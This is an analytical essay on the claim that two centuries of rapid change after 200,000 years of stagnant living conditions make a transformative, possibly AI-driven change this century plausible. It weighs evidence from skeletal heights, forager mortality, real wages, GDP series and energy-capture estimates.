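# Expecting transformative change this century after 200,000 years of slow change in living conditions

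## The argument and its terms

*Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old. For nearly all of that time, as far as anyone can reconstruct, living conditions changed little from one generation to the next. Living conditions here means what a typical person eats and owns, their shelter, their health and how long they live. This slow pace began to change around 1800, first in Britain and later in most of the world. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser estimates that average life expectancy worldwide changed by perhaps five years over the recorded centuries before industry, then rose by about 36 years by 2000.

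Living conditions changed greatly in two centuries after 200,000 years of slow change. Some writers argue that people alive today should therefore take seriously the prospect of another change as large within this century.

### The steps

The published versions differ, but the reasoning comes down to something like this:

1. For about 200,000 years, living conditions were nearly static.
2. People therefore expected the future to resemble the past.
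3. The last two centuries broke the pattern.
4. The present is thus an unusual time, and "more of the same" is not a safe default.
5. So a transformation this century deserves a serious probability.

The long stasis and the break that ended it are historical claims, which skeletons, wage records and population estimates can support or undermine. The claim of stasis denies only a lasting rise in living conditions, so it allows for good centuries, bad centuries and a growing population. This is a fairly ordinary view in economic history. In *Nobel Prize in Economics* (2025), the economist Bruno Caprettini writes that all societies stagnated until 1800 and that children re-lived the lives of their parents. He allows for "efflorescences" (Jack Goldstone's word for periods of rising prosperity that later ended), but says that war, epidemics and natural disasters wiped out the gains within a few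 generations. Joel Mokyr, one of the economists who won the prize, takes a similar view. According to KUOW's *A Nobel Prize for explaining when technology leads to growth* (2025), he finds breakthroughs and some growth in many earlier societies, but no lasting escape from stagnation before Britain's.

It is harder to establish what people expected. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a thesis much like step 2, but the evidence for it has to come from what people believed. The word "therefore" marks an inference from their living conditions, and someone in a static world might still expect ruin, salvation, or better times under the next king.

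From there the argument is mostly inference. The claim that the present is unusual is still a historical comparison, but "not a safe default" is advice about forecasting, and that advice alone does not establish the conclusion. If today's steady growth is a bad guide to the coming centuries, growth could speed up, but it could also fade away or end in a catastrophe, and a person who accepts the first four steps can consistently bet on fading. A serious probability of transformation requires a further premise, either that the long record contains an upward trend that will continue, or that some identifiable cause of change is on its way. Proponents offer both, and the cause they name is artificial intelligence.

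### Karnofsky's version and Roser's

The fullest version of the argument is Holden Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was co-CEO of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy when he wrote it. He shows the size of the world economy on two charts that use the same historical data. The chart that starts in 1950 shows steady growth of a few percent a year, and he calls the outlook that goes with it "Business As Usual". On the chart that starts in 5000 BC, the line is almost flat for most of its length and then rises almost vertically. He argues that growth at this pace cannot last, and that we should be ready for stagnation, explosion or collapse.

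Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He bases these numbers mainly on a separate estimate of when it will become affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks that people do, not on the historical charts. He uses the history to answer readers who find such a forecast too wild to consider. In an appendix on Cold Takes, he writes that if better data showed little acceleration in the economic record, he would think his arguments somewhat weaker but his conclusions still about right.

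Max Roser makes his version of the argument mostly with a picture. In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), he draws the history of technology as a spiral in which each turn stands for 200,000 years. It begins at the centre with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and reaches the control of fire after twelve turns. Our own species appears only in the last turn or so. Roser unrolls the final 12,000 years to make room for agriculture, writing and the wheel, which came several thousand years apart, and stretches the scale again from 1800 to fit later inventions.

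Roser measures change against a human lifetime. In the past, he writes, the technologies people grew up with were still central to their lives in old age, whereas many people alive for the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 also saw the moon landing 66 years later. He gives no growth rates and no probabilities of his own for a transformation. He concludes only that he will likely see technologies in his lifetime that now seem unimaginable to him, and adds that AI might compress decades of change into a year.

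A timeline of inventions depends on who picks the inventions. Karnofsky uses similar evidence, Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which starts in 4 million BC and covers the years after 1500 in 553 of its 654 pages. He concedes that reference works may favour the recent past. Roser's spiral could have the same bias, but only an enormous bias could produce a contrast this large if there were no real difference.

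Neither Karnofsky nor Roser rests his case mainly on living conditions. Karnofsky's growth charts are about the size of the economy, and Roser's spiral is about tools. Karnofsky addresses living conditions in a different essay, *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, where he concludes that life has improved for about 200 years and did not clearly improve in the 10,000 years before. He adds that he could easily imagine changing his mind because the data are so thin.

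### Where the 200,000 years come from

The figure of 200,000 years comes from fossils. According to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, the firmest evidence of early *Homo sapiens* until 2017 was fossils about 200,000 years old from two sites in Ethiopia. In *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, Hublin, Ben-Ncer, Bailey and colleagues (2017) described remains that they dated to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000. These people had faces and teeth much like ours but a more primitive braincase.

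Researchers dispute whether they count as *Homo sapiens*. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks told Scientific American that they may have kept the facial features of a much older population. Robert Foley of Cambridge, speaking to Nature Middle East (2017), described the Africa of that time as a mosaic of populations, one of which became predominant tens of thousands of years later. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask what year the species began. Hublin and colleagues leave open whether the modern form emerged quickly about 200,000 years ago or gradually over 400,000 years. Karnofsky says humans have existed for anywhere from 50,000 to about 5 million years, depending on the definition of "human".

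Hardly anything in the argument turns on this. Two centuries are 0.1% of 200,000 years, 0.06% of 315,000 and 0.4% of 50,000, so the recent period is a sliver on any of these dates. (The start date does enter one calculation, the odds that any given century is the most important of all.)

The lack of figures for most of the period is a bigger problem. The world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* (2026) starts in the year 1, so it covers about 1% of the 200,000 years. Economists have to estimate anything earlier by working backwards from later data. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Brad DeLong took estimates of population, worked out how they correlated with income in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and used that correlation to infer incomes in early history.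 The resulting estimates are a reasonable guess, but they aren't independent evidence that early incomes were flat.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by *g* percent a year doubles in about 70/*g* years. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*/100), and the 70 is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, rounded for convenience. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth and in about 700 years at 0.1%.

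*This could be the most important century*, 80,000 Hours' short restatement of Karnofsky's case, puts growth in the world economy at under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and over 2% a year since about 1800. At 0.1% a year, output grows by about 7% over a seventy-year life, which a person could easily miss among good and bad harvests. At 2% a year, output quadruples over the same period.

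Average growth over the life of the species must have been very far below 0.1% a year, with long stretches of no growth at all. An economy that grew by a steady 0.1% a year would be about 22,000 times its original size after 10,000 years. After 200,000 years the factor would be around 10<sup>87</sup>, which exceeds the number of atoms in the galaxy.

### Total output and output per person

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. The sum over all economies is world product. Divide GDP by population, adjust for prices, and the result is GDP per person. For small rates, the three kinds of growth are related by simple addition:

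growth of total output ≈ growth of population + growth of output per person

Total output can grow while output per person stays the same. In one data set that Karnofsky uses, world population rises from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million in 7,000 BCE. If output per person stayed constant, world product grew to two and a half times its original size over those 3,000 years, or about 0.03% a year, while the average person was no richer. Karnofsky suspects that the average person ended up worse off.

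Income per person later grew, but very slowly. HumanProgress' *Global income is rising*, a page on an advocacy site, cites the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates that it was about $800 a year in the year 1, the same a thousand years later, and about $1,140 in 1800, all in 2011 dollars. That is an average growth rate of 0.02% a year, at which income takes some 3,500 years to double. GDP per person is only a proxy for living conditions, since people can become richer without becoming healthier or freer. Karnofsky thinks this may well have happened between the rise of farming and the time of Rome.

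Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours quote growth rates for total output, whereas the claim of stasis is about the typical person's living conditions. An argument that moves from flat living conditions to an accelerating world economy needs an explanation of how the two are connected. One explanation, which may be right, is that a growing population eventually produces the ideas that make everyone richer, but that is a theory of growth and needs its own evidence.

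### What counts as transformative

Transformative change means change in how people live on the scale of the agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) defined "transformative AI" by this comparison, and Muehlhauser applied "transformative" to developments of any kind.

The Agricultural Revolution, or Neolithic Revolution, began around 10,000 BCE, when people started to live off domesticated plants and livestock. Farming let large populations stay in one place, and it brought formal hierarchy and often slavery.

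The Industrial Revolution was the spread of steam power and machinery through the British economy, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1830. Other countries followed, and world measures of health and income began to rise between roughly 1800 and 1880. Ordinary people in Britain saw slow gains at first. According to estimates quoted in Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017), private consumption per person rose by only about 22% between 1760 and 1831, or less than 0.3% a year. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, puts the turning point at 1870 and notes that in 1871 John Stuart Mill saw no reason to withdraw his judgment that mechanical inventions had yet to change human destiny. "The last two centuries" is therefore another round figure, and the break may have come closer to 150 years ago.

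The definition of "transformative" sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser judges that even a universal cure for cancer would have far less impact than AI capable of automating most human labour. He later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most readers took the definition to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually denotes a much smaller change. On his charts of human well-being and empowerment, the Black Death and both world wars are minor events next to what followed the Industrial Revolution.

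One objection to this definition, found in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution". It seems right to test this objection against the two historical cases, which had different effects. Industry raised both the number of people and their living conditions, while farming raised the number of people but, if Karnofsky is right, made the typical life worse. Farming also arose during the long stasis, so a change can be transformative without any improvement in living conditions. A forecast of transformative change this century is therefore not a forecast of better lives, and Karnofsky himself calls it very unclear whether the change he expects would be good or bad.

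## Food, health and income before 1800

The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) argues in *A Farewell to Alms* that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC, and he suspects that most people were worse off. By his account, the English and Dutch of the eighteenth century lived about as well as people in the Neolithic, the first farming age, while most people in China and Japan lived worse. The economist Robert Lucas (2004) similarly writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that income per person in every society stayed at around $400 to $800 a year, in 1985 dollars, until about 1750 or 1800.

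The two claims are less consistent than they seem. Clark puts average income in England before 1800 at $2,828 in 2005 dollars. American prices a little less than doubled between 1985 and 2005, so Lucas's upper limit is roughly $1,450 in 2005 dollars, about half of Clark's figure. Lucas also doubts that incomes in different societies ever differed by much more than a factor of two, whereas Clark finds day wages that differ by a factor of seven. They agree only that there was no upward trend, but that is enough to support the claim of stasis.

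Clark's book drew criticism. In a review, Roderick Floud (2008) complained that the claims made for it were exaggerated. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* (2008), counted unchanging living standards over 100,000 years among its "striking claims". Ian Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, calls Clark's graph of world income since the Stone Age made up. Morris's criticism of the graph is fair, but Clark also presents a good deal of data, some of which is hard to explain away.

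### Height

Researchers estimate how tall people were from the length of their arm and leg bones. Height is a useful measure of diet and health because children who eat badly or are often ill stop growing for a while and only partly catch up. It can also be estimated for people who lived long before written records.

In the European collections that Clark tabulates, men averaged 168 cm tall in the Mesolithic, the last period before farming, and 167 cm in the Neolithic. Norwegians of the 1700s averaged 165 cm, Hollanders of 1600 to 1800 averaged 167 cm, and Londoners of 1700 to 1850 averaged 170 cm. Clark also plots average height by century for 9,477 European skeletons dated between the year 1 and 1800, and the averages show no trend.

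He goes further and says that people before the birth of Christ were taller than the English and Dutch of the eighteenth century, but his table barely supports this. The eight collections from before Christ average 167.5 cm and the three late European ones 167.3 cm, with London above both averages. The bones are good evidence that height did not rise, though only weak evidence of a decline.

Clark concedes that many collections are small, that the people in them may have been unusually rich or poor, and that the step from bone length to height adds error. Ancestry is a further complication. Clark assumes that nearly all populations have the same genetic potential for height, but Europe's first farmers descended largely from migrants out of Anatolia, so a difference between them and the earlier foragers could be partly inherited. (DNA from the same skeletons offers a way to separate inheritance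 from diet and disease.)

Tall people didn't necessarily live in fortunate societies, either. Men in Hawaii and New Zealand before European contact averaged 173 to 174 cm, with stone tools and no metals. Clark puts this down to high death rates from infanticide, war and human sacrifice, which kept numbers down and left more food for the survivors. (The islands had no malaria to keep numbers down instead.)

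### Length of life

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which people would die if the death rates of the moment continued throughout their lives. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, estimated it for recent foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, from records and interviews about actual deaths. They fitted each group's risk of death at age *x* with a curve in three parts:

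h(x) = a<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−b<sub>1</sub>x</sup> + a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>e<sup>b<sub>3</sub>x</sup>

The first term is the risk particular to infancy, which falls as a child grows. The second is a constant risk from causes such as accidents. The third is the risk from ageing, which rises by a fixed percentage each year.

Estimated life expectancy at birth among foragers was 37 years for the Ache of Paraguay, 36 for the !Kung of Botswana, 34 for the Hadza of Tanzania, 27 for the Hiwi of Venezuela and 21 for the Agta of the Philippines. In Sweden in 1751–59, where parish registers provide excellent data, it was 34. On average, 57% of forager children reached the age of 15, compared with 60% in Sweden. Foragers and Swedes who reached 45 could both expect to live about 20 more years.

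So many people died as small children that a life expectancy of 34 is a poor guide to how long adults typically lived. Among people who survived childhood, the most common age at death was about 72, for both the foragers and the Swedes.

These figures come from living foragers because skeletons give much lower and less believable estimates. Studies of prehistoric cemeteries usually put life expectancy before farming at 15 to 20 years, with only 2 to 9% of people surviving to 50. Gurven and Kaplan note that the implied death rate at 45 is more than seven times that of living foragers, and higher than that of captive chimpanzees. Prehistoric people cannot have been so different genetically, so something must be wrong with the samples or the methods used to estimate age at death. Older adults' bones survive less well, and archaeologists have trouble telling a 50-year-old's skeleton from a 70-year-old's.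 When Gurven and Kaplan replaced the suspect part of the prehistoric curve with values similar to those of living foragers, life expectancy rose from 20 to either 28 or 33, depending on which value they changed.

Living foragers are an imperfect guide to earlier ones, however. The average group in the sample was growing by about 1% a year, a rate that would multiply a population by about 21,000 in a thousand years. At the same birth rate, a population would stay constant only if 41% of children reached 15. Gurven and Kaplan suggest that earlier foragers may have had higher death rates, particularly from violence, or that good decades alternated with disastrous crashes. Either way, the average forager of the distant past probably had a shorter life than the Hadza or the Ache of the twentieth century. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* similarly suggests that the Hiwi, among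 whom killings were frequent, may represent the Paleolithic better than the groups researchers usually cite, which have lower death rates.

The match between foragers and eighteenth-century Swedes may therefore hide some improvement, but hardly a large one, since Swedish life expectancy was still only 34 at the end of the period.

### Deaths in childhood

Most of the variation in life expectancy between these groups comes from deaths in early life. Volk and Atkinson's *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (2013) compiled rates for 20 hunter-gatherer populations and 43 historical ones. On average, about 27% of infants in their data died before their first birthday and 47% of children died before puberty, according to Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018).

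An average across so many cultures shows how common child deaths were, but not whether they became rarer over time. The comparison with Sweden is more informative about change. Among foragers, 43% of children died before 15, compared with 40% in Sweden. The main weakness is undercounting, because parents and officials often fail to report babies who lived only a few days. Gurven and Kaplan suspect this in their data for Aboriginal Australians. The two studies also can't be fully independent, because very few forager groups have usable records. Still, undercounting would have to be far worse in the forager data than in Swedish parish records to hide a big fall before 1800. The fall after 1800 is too large for these problems to cast doubt on it.

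### Whether farming made people sicker

Many archaeologists believe that health got worse when people took up farming. At a number of early farming sites, they find more tooth decay, more defects in tooth enamel (which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth) and more of the porous patches on the skull that they associate with anaemia or infection. Early farmers ate a narrower diet and lived close to their animals, their neighbours and their own waste, which plausibly explains the decline in health.

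A well-known reply, called the osteological paradox, is that more damaged skeletons could mean more people were surviving illness. A child who dies of an infection within a week has no time to develop marks on the bones, whereas a child who is ill for months and recovers will carry the marks for life. Ages at death can also mislead. A growing population has many children, so more of its dead are children, and the average age in the cemetery falls even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. Gurven and Kaplan note that researchers who wrongly assume a population was stable will usually overestimate its death rate. This matters for early farmers because their numbers grew.

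The paradox makes the evidence ambiguous, but it doesn't show that farmers were healthy. Living groups don't settle the question either. Among people who combine foraging with small gardens, 64% of children reach 15, compared with 57% among pure foragers, and adult death rates are about the same. Results vary when foragers settle down. The !Kung and the Ache lived longer after settling, but the Agta who became landless peasants lost more of their children, and malaria, tuberculosis and other infections reached epidemic levels among them. Gurven and Kaplan add that many groups who settled recently also received vaccines and better sanitation. They expect that without such help, settling down made health worse or at best left it unchanged.

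Clark argues that farming also brought longer hours. In 13 societies where people still live by hunting or simple farming, men work a median of 5.9 hours a day, including food preparation and child care. English labourers in 1800 averaged eight or nine hours a day over the whole year, counting only paid work. But some of the 13 groups are farmers, and they don't work noticeably more than the others. The Shipibo of Peru, who farm and fish, work 3.4 hours a day, while the Ache, who hunt, work 6.9. So long hours seem to have come with later, more crowded agrarian societies rather than with the first crops. The same may be true of disease. In a post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes the change as a move from mostly nomadic to mostly settled life, and settling could easily have harmed health more than the switch to grain did.

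Early farming probably harmed health in at least some places, though nobody can say by how much. If it did, living conditions were not constant, but that is consistent with stasis as defined here, which rules out only a lasting rise.

### What a day's work would buy

A real wage is a wage divided by prices, so it measures how many goods a worker can buy. England has the longest good series of real wages because many of its medieval account books survive. Clark worked out what building labourers and farm workers could buy with a day's pay in each decade from 1209 to 1809. He took his basket of goods from 1790s surveys of poor families, who spent 75% of their money on food and most of the rest on clothes, housing and heating.

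Farm workers' real wages were higher than in 1800 in 39 of the 60 decades. They were lower than in 1800 around 1300, and highest between 1400 and 1549, after the Black Death. Wages fluctuated much more within the six centuries than they changed from beginning to end. Series for northern Italy and the Netherlands also show higher wages at earlier dates than in 1800.

Prices for a whole basket of goods rarely survive from before 1200, so Clark measures earlier wages in the pounds of wheat a day's unskilled work would buy.

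| Place | Period | Wheat per day's work (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Babylonia, farm work | 1800–1600 BC | 15 |
| Assyria, farm work | 1500–1350 BC | 10 |
| Athens | 408 BC | 30 |
| Athens | 328 BC | 24 |
| Roman Egypt, farm work | about AD 250 | 8 |
| Amsterdam | 1780–1800 | 21 |
| Istanbul | 1780–1800 | 18 |
| London | 1780–1800 | 16 |
| England, farm work | 1780–1800 | 11 |
| Milan | 1780–1800 | 5.6 |
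| Kyoto | 1791–1800 | 4.5 |

A Babylonian farm worker could apparently buy more wheat with a day's pay than an English one more than 3,500 years later. Clark concludes that there was no gain over the whole period. The table of wheat wages is hard to reconcile with a steady rise, but it has only a handful of ancient entries, and a comparison of Roman Egypt with England alone would show an improvement. Wages measured in wheat also look high wherever wheat is cheap. Clark admits that this makes Poland, which grew grain for export, look better off than it was.

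Even the English series tracks daily wages rather than yearly income. If labourers worked more days in 1800 than in 1450, their families could have bought more over the year even though the daily wage had fallen. Allen prices the cheapest set of goods on which a family could survive and calculates how many such sets a year's earnings would buy. This makes very different countries easier to compare, but he has to guess how many days people worked. Wage data also leave out peasants who worked their own land, and a fixed set of goods doesn't account for new ones.

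Clark checks the wages against diets, but his evidence on diets is weaker. In surveys from 1787 to 1796, members of English farm labourers' families, including children, ate about 1,500 kilocalories a day on average. The median for 12 recent groups of foragers and simple farmers is about 2,340. But Clark also says that the English families spent about 40% of their food money on meat, dairy, beer, sugar and other costly items, which very poor people do not buy. The low calorie figure is hard to reconcile with this spending, because people who were that hungry would have bought more bread. The surveys probably missed some of what the families ate.

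### GDP per person

Most long-run charts of income draw on the work of Angus Maddison, which researchers at the University of Groningen continue as the Maddison Project. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) covers 169 countries up to 2022, but its early coverage is much thinner. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the release has estimates for 13 countries going back to the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. These estimates show pockets of growth before 1820, with the world economy accelerating only after that.

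The oldest figures are little more than informed guesses. CCCOnline's textbook page *Reading* reproduces a table from the project's 2013 update, in which every estimate for the year 1 is a round number between $600 and $800. The estimate for northern Italy rises from $800 in the year 1 to $1,588 in 1300. If that is right, income there nearly doubled, which is a large change, but it took thirteen centuries.

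The choice of benchmark year for prices adds further uncertainty. Economists compare countries' incomes in a single year, such as 1990 or 2011, and then work backwards using each country's growth rates. Bolt and van Zanden, in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine how the choice of year biases the results. If the benchmark makes a country look 20% too rich, every earlier figure for that country is also 20% too high. This doesn't change its growth rate, but it makes its early income look further above bare survival than it was.

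### Figures that assume the answer

Lucas's estimate of $400 to $800 is the clearest case of one that cannot serve as evidence for stasis. He reasons that people in ancient China cannot have had much less than people in the China of 1960, or the population would have shrunk. He also argues that no society can have had twice as much as today's poor countries, since Herodotus, Marco Polo or Adam Smith would have mentioned it. He therefore takes $600, give or take $200, as the income of every society before 1750. He calculates world production for earlier dates by multiplying population by a roughly constant income. Production and population therefore run in parallel on his chart until 1800, which Lucas acknowledges is a result of his assumption. In a later paper, he gives $500 to $800 for ordinary working people, in the prices of the time he was writing. Prices had risen since 1985, the base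 year for his first estimate, so almost the same numbers now stood for a lower income.

Neither argument for the assumption is strong. A traveller might notice that one country was twice as rich as its neighbour, but nobody could notice a country's income doubling over a thousand years. Clark gives a good reason to distrust the comparison with today's poorest countries. Vaccines, antibiotics and public health measures now allow populations to grow at incomes that would once have made them shrink. In 2000 Tanzania's income per person was a fifth of what Clark estimates for pre-industrial England, yet its population was growing by 2.1% a year. Modern poverty may therefore be deeper than most pre-industrial poverty, which would make Lucas's figures too low.

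GDP series have a milder form of the same problem. Records of total output are rare before 1800, so economic historians often infer income from wages, food prices and the share of people living in towns. A series built this way partly repeats the wage evidence. The oldest estimates, such as those DeLong derived from population, depend on a theory about how poor people must have been.

Heights, death rates and real wages avoid this circularity, because researchers get them from bones, registers and account books without assuming anything about early incomes. Even Morris, who rejects the idea of stasis based on his estimates of energy use, accepts that diets and health were typically no better in Columbus's day than in 4000 BCE.

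Heights can rule out a tenfold rise in income before 1800, but they could easily miss a doubling. Dutch soldiers of the 1830s averaged 167 cm, and Dutch men today average about 178 cm. Clark says that people in the richest countries now live 10 to 20 times better than the world average of 1800. If Dutch incomes rose about tenfold, average height rose by roughly 3 cm for each doubling of income, and the ancient collections differ from each other by more than that. The English wage series would show a doubling in the daily wage, but it covers only six centuries.

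The oldest European skeletons in Clark's tables are from the Mesolithic, about 12,000 years ago. For the roughly 90,000 years between 100,000 BC and the Mesolithic, he relies on evidence from living foragers, which supports his argument only if foraging life was much the same then as in the twentieth century.

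## What did improve before 1800

Bones, death rates and wheat wages are mostly evidence about food and illness. Living conditions also include housing and possessions, and a family can get a sounder roof, iron tools and spare clothes without its members growing taller. Most of the case that living conditions improved before 1800 concerns housing and possessions like these. Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, makes that case most forcefully, arguing that Lucas and Clark are both wrong and that people have been growing more prosperous for at least 45,000 years.

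### Energy capture

Morris measures prosperity by energy capture, which is all the energy a person takes from the surroundings in a day. It includes food, animal feed, fuel, wind and water power, and the materials in buildings, clothes and tools. The unit is the kilocalorie, the "calorie" of food labels. An adult needs to eat about 2,000 a day and cannot eat much more than 3,000 for long without becoming ill, so a large rise in energy capture has to come mainly from fuel, materials and animals.

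The geoscientist Earl Cook made the first attempt at such a series in 1971. He estimated about 2,000 kilocalories a day for *Homo habilis*, an early relative of ours, 12,000 for the farmers of 5000 BCE, 26,000 for those of north-west Europe around 1400, and 230,000 for North Americans of his time. The rise from first to last is 115-fold, or about two orders of magnitude, though Morris calls it three. Cook gave no sources, but when Morris rebuilt the series from excavations, written records and studies of living peoples, he kept getting similar numbers, although he cut the figure for 5000 BCE to 8,000.

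The table gives his estimate for the leading region of the world at each date.

| Date | Kilocalories per person per day | Leading region |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | South-west Asia |
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | South-west Asia |
| 4000 BCE | 10,000 | South-west Asia |
| 1300 BCE | 21,500 | Egypt and south-west Asia |
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 | Egypt and south-west Asia |
| 100 CE | 31,000 | Roman Italy |
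| 600 CE | 27,000 | China |
| 1100 CE | 30,000 | China |
| 1500 CE | 30,000 | China |
| 1800 CE | 38,000 | Britain |
| 2000 CE | 230,000 | United States |

Energy capture fell between 1200 and 1000 BCE, when the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed, and again between about 100 and 600 CE, as the great empires from Italy to China broke up. Morris says energy capture regained the Roman level only around 1100, in China under the Song dynasty. In the table, Song China scores slightly below that level, and the leading region of 1500 had no more energy per person than Roman Italy. Morris accepts that there was no net gain over those fourteen centuries. He attributes this to a limit on what a society could do with muscle, wood, wind and water.

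He estimates that energy capture doubled about every 2,500 years between 10,000 BCE and 1800, and about every 75 years since then. The scores in the table imply slower early growth, with a doubling roughly every 4,000 years. At either early rate, energy capture grew by 1 or 2% in a seventy-year life.

### Objections to the energy figures

Morris's series shows the highest score anywhere in the world, whereas the claim of stasis is about the typical person. Italy, for example, was about two-thirds richer than the rest of the Roman Empire by Maddison's estimate, because taxes and tribute flowed into it. Tracking only the highest score also hides disasters. When Mesopotamian states collapsed around 2200 BCE, the score kept rising because Egypt had recovered by the next date Morris measured. The highest score also tends to rise as the number of societies grows, even if the average doesn't change.

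The figures also involve a lot of guesswork. For the 13,500 years between the late Ice Age and 500 BCE, Morris fixed the two ends and filled in the middle with estimates that fitted the archaeology and gave a believable rate of growth. He admits he has no firm basis for the first step, a rise of 1,000 kilocalories by 10,800 BCE. He rejected Cook's figure for 5000 BCE partly because it would have made later growth too fast or too slow. The series therefore accelerates smoothly partly because of his views about how growth should look, much as Lucas's line is flat because he assumed a constant income.

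Experts disagree widely even about Rome. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil's comparison with modern America implies that Romans used between 4,600 and 7,700 kilocalories per person a day, at most a quarter of Morris's figure. Morris replies that this would put Rome level with some of the simplest farming societies on record, and that it conflicts with Smil's own estimates of how much wood pre-industrial people burned. Malanima (2013), in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, holds that energy use per head was the same in all agrarian societies from the fifth millennium BCE to the nineteenth century, whereas on Morris's scores it at least tripled. Malanima describes a system of food, firewood and fodder, while Morris also counts building materials, metals and cloth. This difference may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

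Clark raised a further problem in a 2014 review. Energy capture includes what farm animals eat, which is roughly ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat. If the vegetation eaten by wild animals were counted the same way, a forager's 500 daily calories of venison would count as 5,000, more than the 4,000 that Morris allows for everything in 14,000 BCE, and much of the later rise would disappear. Morris answers that foragers ate far more plants than archaeologists once believed, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

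In *How Big Should Historians Think?*, Pomeranz found the book that introduced Morris's index unpersuasive on most of its key points, although that book was mainly about why the West came to dominate.

Even perfect figures for energy capture would be a doubtful guide to welfare. People in cold places burn more wood than people in the tropics but may be no more comfortable. Temples, palaces and warships also count as energy capture, whoever benefits from them. Researchers estimate that Neanderthals needed 3,000 to 5,500 kilocalories a day, mostly because they had heavy bodies and lived in a cold climate, but that does not mean they were as prosperous as the villagers of 10,000 BCE.

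These objections cast the most doubt on the exact numbers and on the claim that prosperity rose relentlessly. The basic comparison between a camp of huts and a Roman town is less affected, because excavators can see the difference in what people built and owned.

### Two graphs of the same numbers

The geographer Alfred Crosby wrote that in the roughly 4,000 years between the age of domestication and the societies that sent Columbus across the Atlantic, "little of importance happened". Morris answers with two graphs of his energy figures from 4000 BCE onward, plotted on a linear scale as the energy flowing through each gram of matter per second. The first, labeled "Something happened", stops at 1492, and its line climbs most of the way up the page. The second, labeled "Nothing happened", continues to 2000.

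Both graphs use the same figures for the years before 1492. The first graph's vertical axis ends at 350,000 units, so the Roman peak of about 300,000 reaches six-sevenths of the full height. The second graph's axis extends to 2.5 million to include the modern world, so the same peak reaches only about an eighth of the height, and everything earlier is squeezed towards the bottom. A linear graph of the full sixteen millennia, in slides from the Hoover Institution (2023), has the same effect.

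A logarithmic scale avoids the problem because equal distances on it represent equal percentage changes. Energy capture rose about 9.5-fold between 14,000 BCE and 1800 and about sixfold since, so the earlier rise takes up more of the graph's height. Morris told 80,000 Hours that his graphs on such a scale show exponential growth going back thousands of years, with an exponent so small that anything took a very long time to happen.

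A line that stays near the bottom of a chart and then shoots up is poor evidence that nothing happened earlier. Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate produces that shape if the chart covers enough time. At a steady 1% a year for a thousand years, half of the final height comes in the last seventy years. Karnofsky's chart of the world economy since 5000 BC has this weakness too. The evidence for a break around 1800 has to come from growth rates, and it is strong. On Morris's figures, energy capture per person has grown thirty to fifty times faster since 1800 than before.

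Morris overreaches when he says that the first graph shows the past from the perspective of the people who lived through it, because the graph covers 5,500 years, far longer than anyone lived. He says elsewhere in the same paper that the accumulation of culture would hardly ever have been visible within one lifetime. That seems right, and it is closer to the second graph than to the first. The first graph doesn't show steady growth either, since the line is at about the same level in 1492 as in the first centuries CE.

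### Better houses, the same diet

Morris agrees with Clark that diet and health had not improved by 1500. He disagrees about manufactured goods, the "wrought commodities" of Thomas Malthus, the economist whose theory of population underlies most claims of stasis. Morris estimates that housing and these goods roughly tripled between 4000 BCE and 1500 CE.

Malthus himself distinguished these goods from food. Their raw materials are plentiful, he wrote, so demand for them will call forth as much as people want, and demand for food has no such power. (The next section explains how population growth kept food scarce.)

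The archaeology of housing supports Morris. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, excavators found the postholes of flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE directly beneath a small mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE. By 4500 BCE, a fairly typical house at Tell Madhhur in Iraq covered 170 square metres, with a waterproof roof, a well and storage rooms. Pottery came into use around 7000 BCE and copper tools and ornaments by 3500 BCE. Archaeologists have not systematically counted household goods over such periods, so "tripled" is an informed impression, but the quantity almost certainly grew.

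A tripling in 5,500 years is growth of 0.02% a year, about the same rate as world income grew between the year 1 and 1800 in Maddison's figures. It also adds less to total consumption than it seems. Suppose poor families at the later date spent three-quarters of their budget on food, as English labourers did in the 1790s. If food stayed the same and everything else tripled, their total consumption rose by only 20%.

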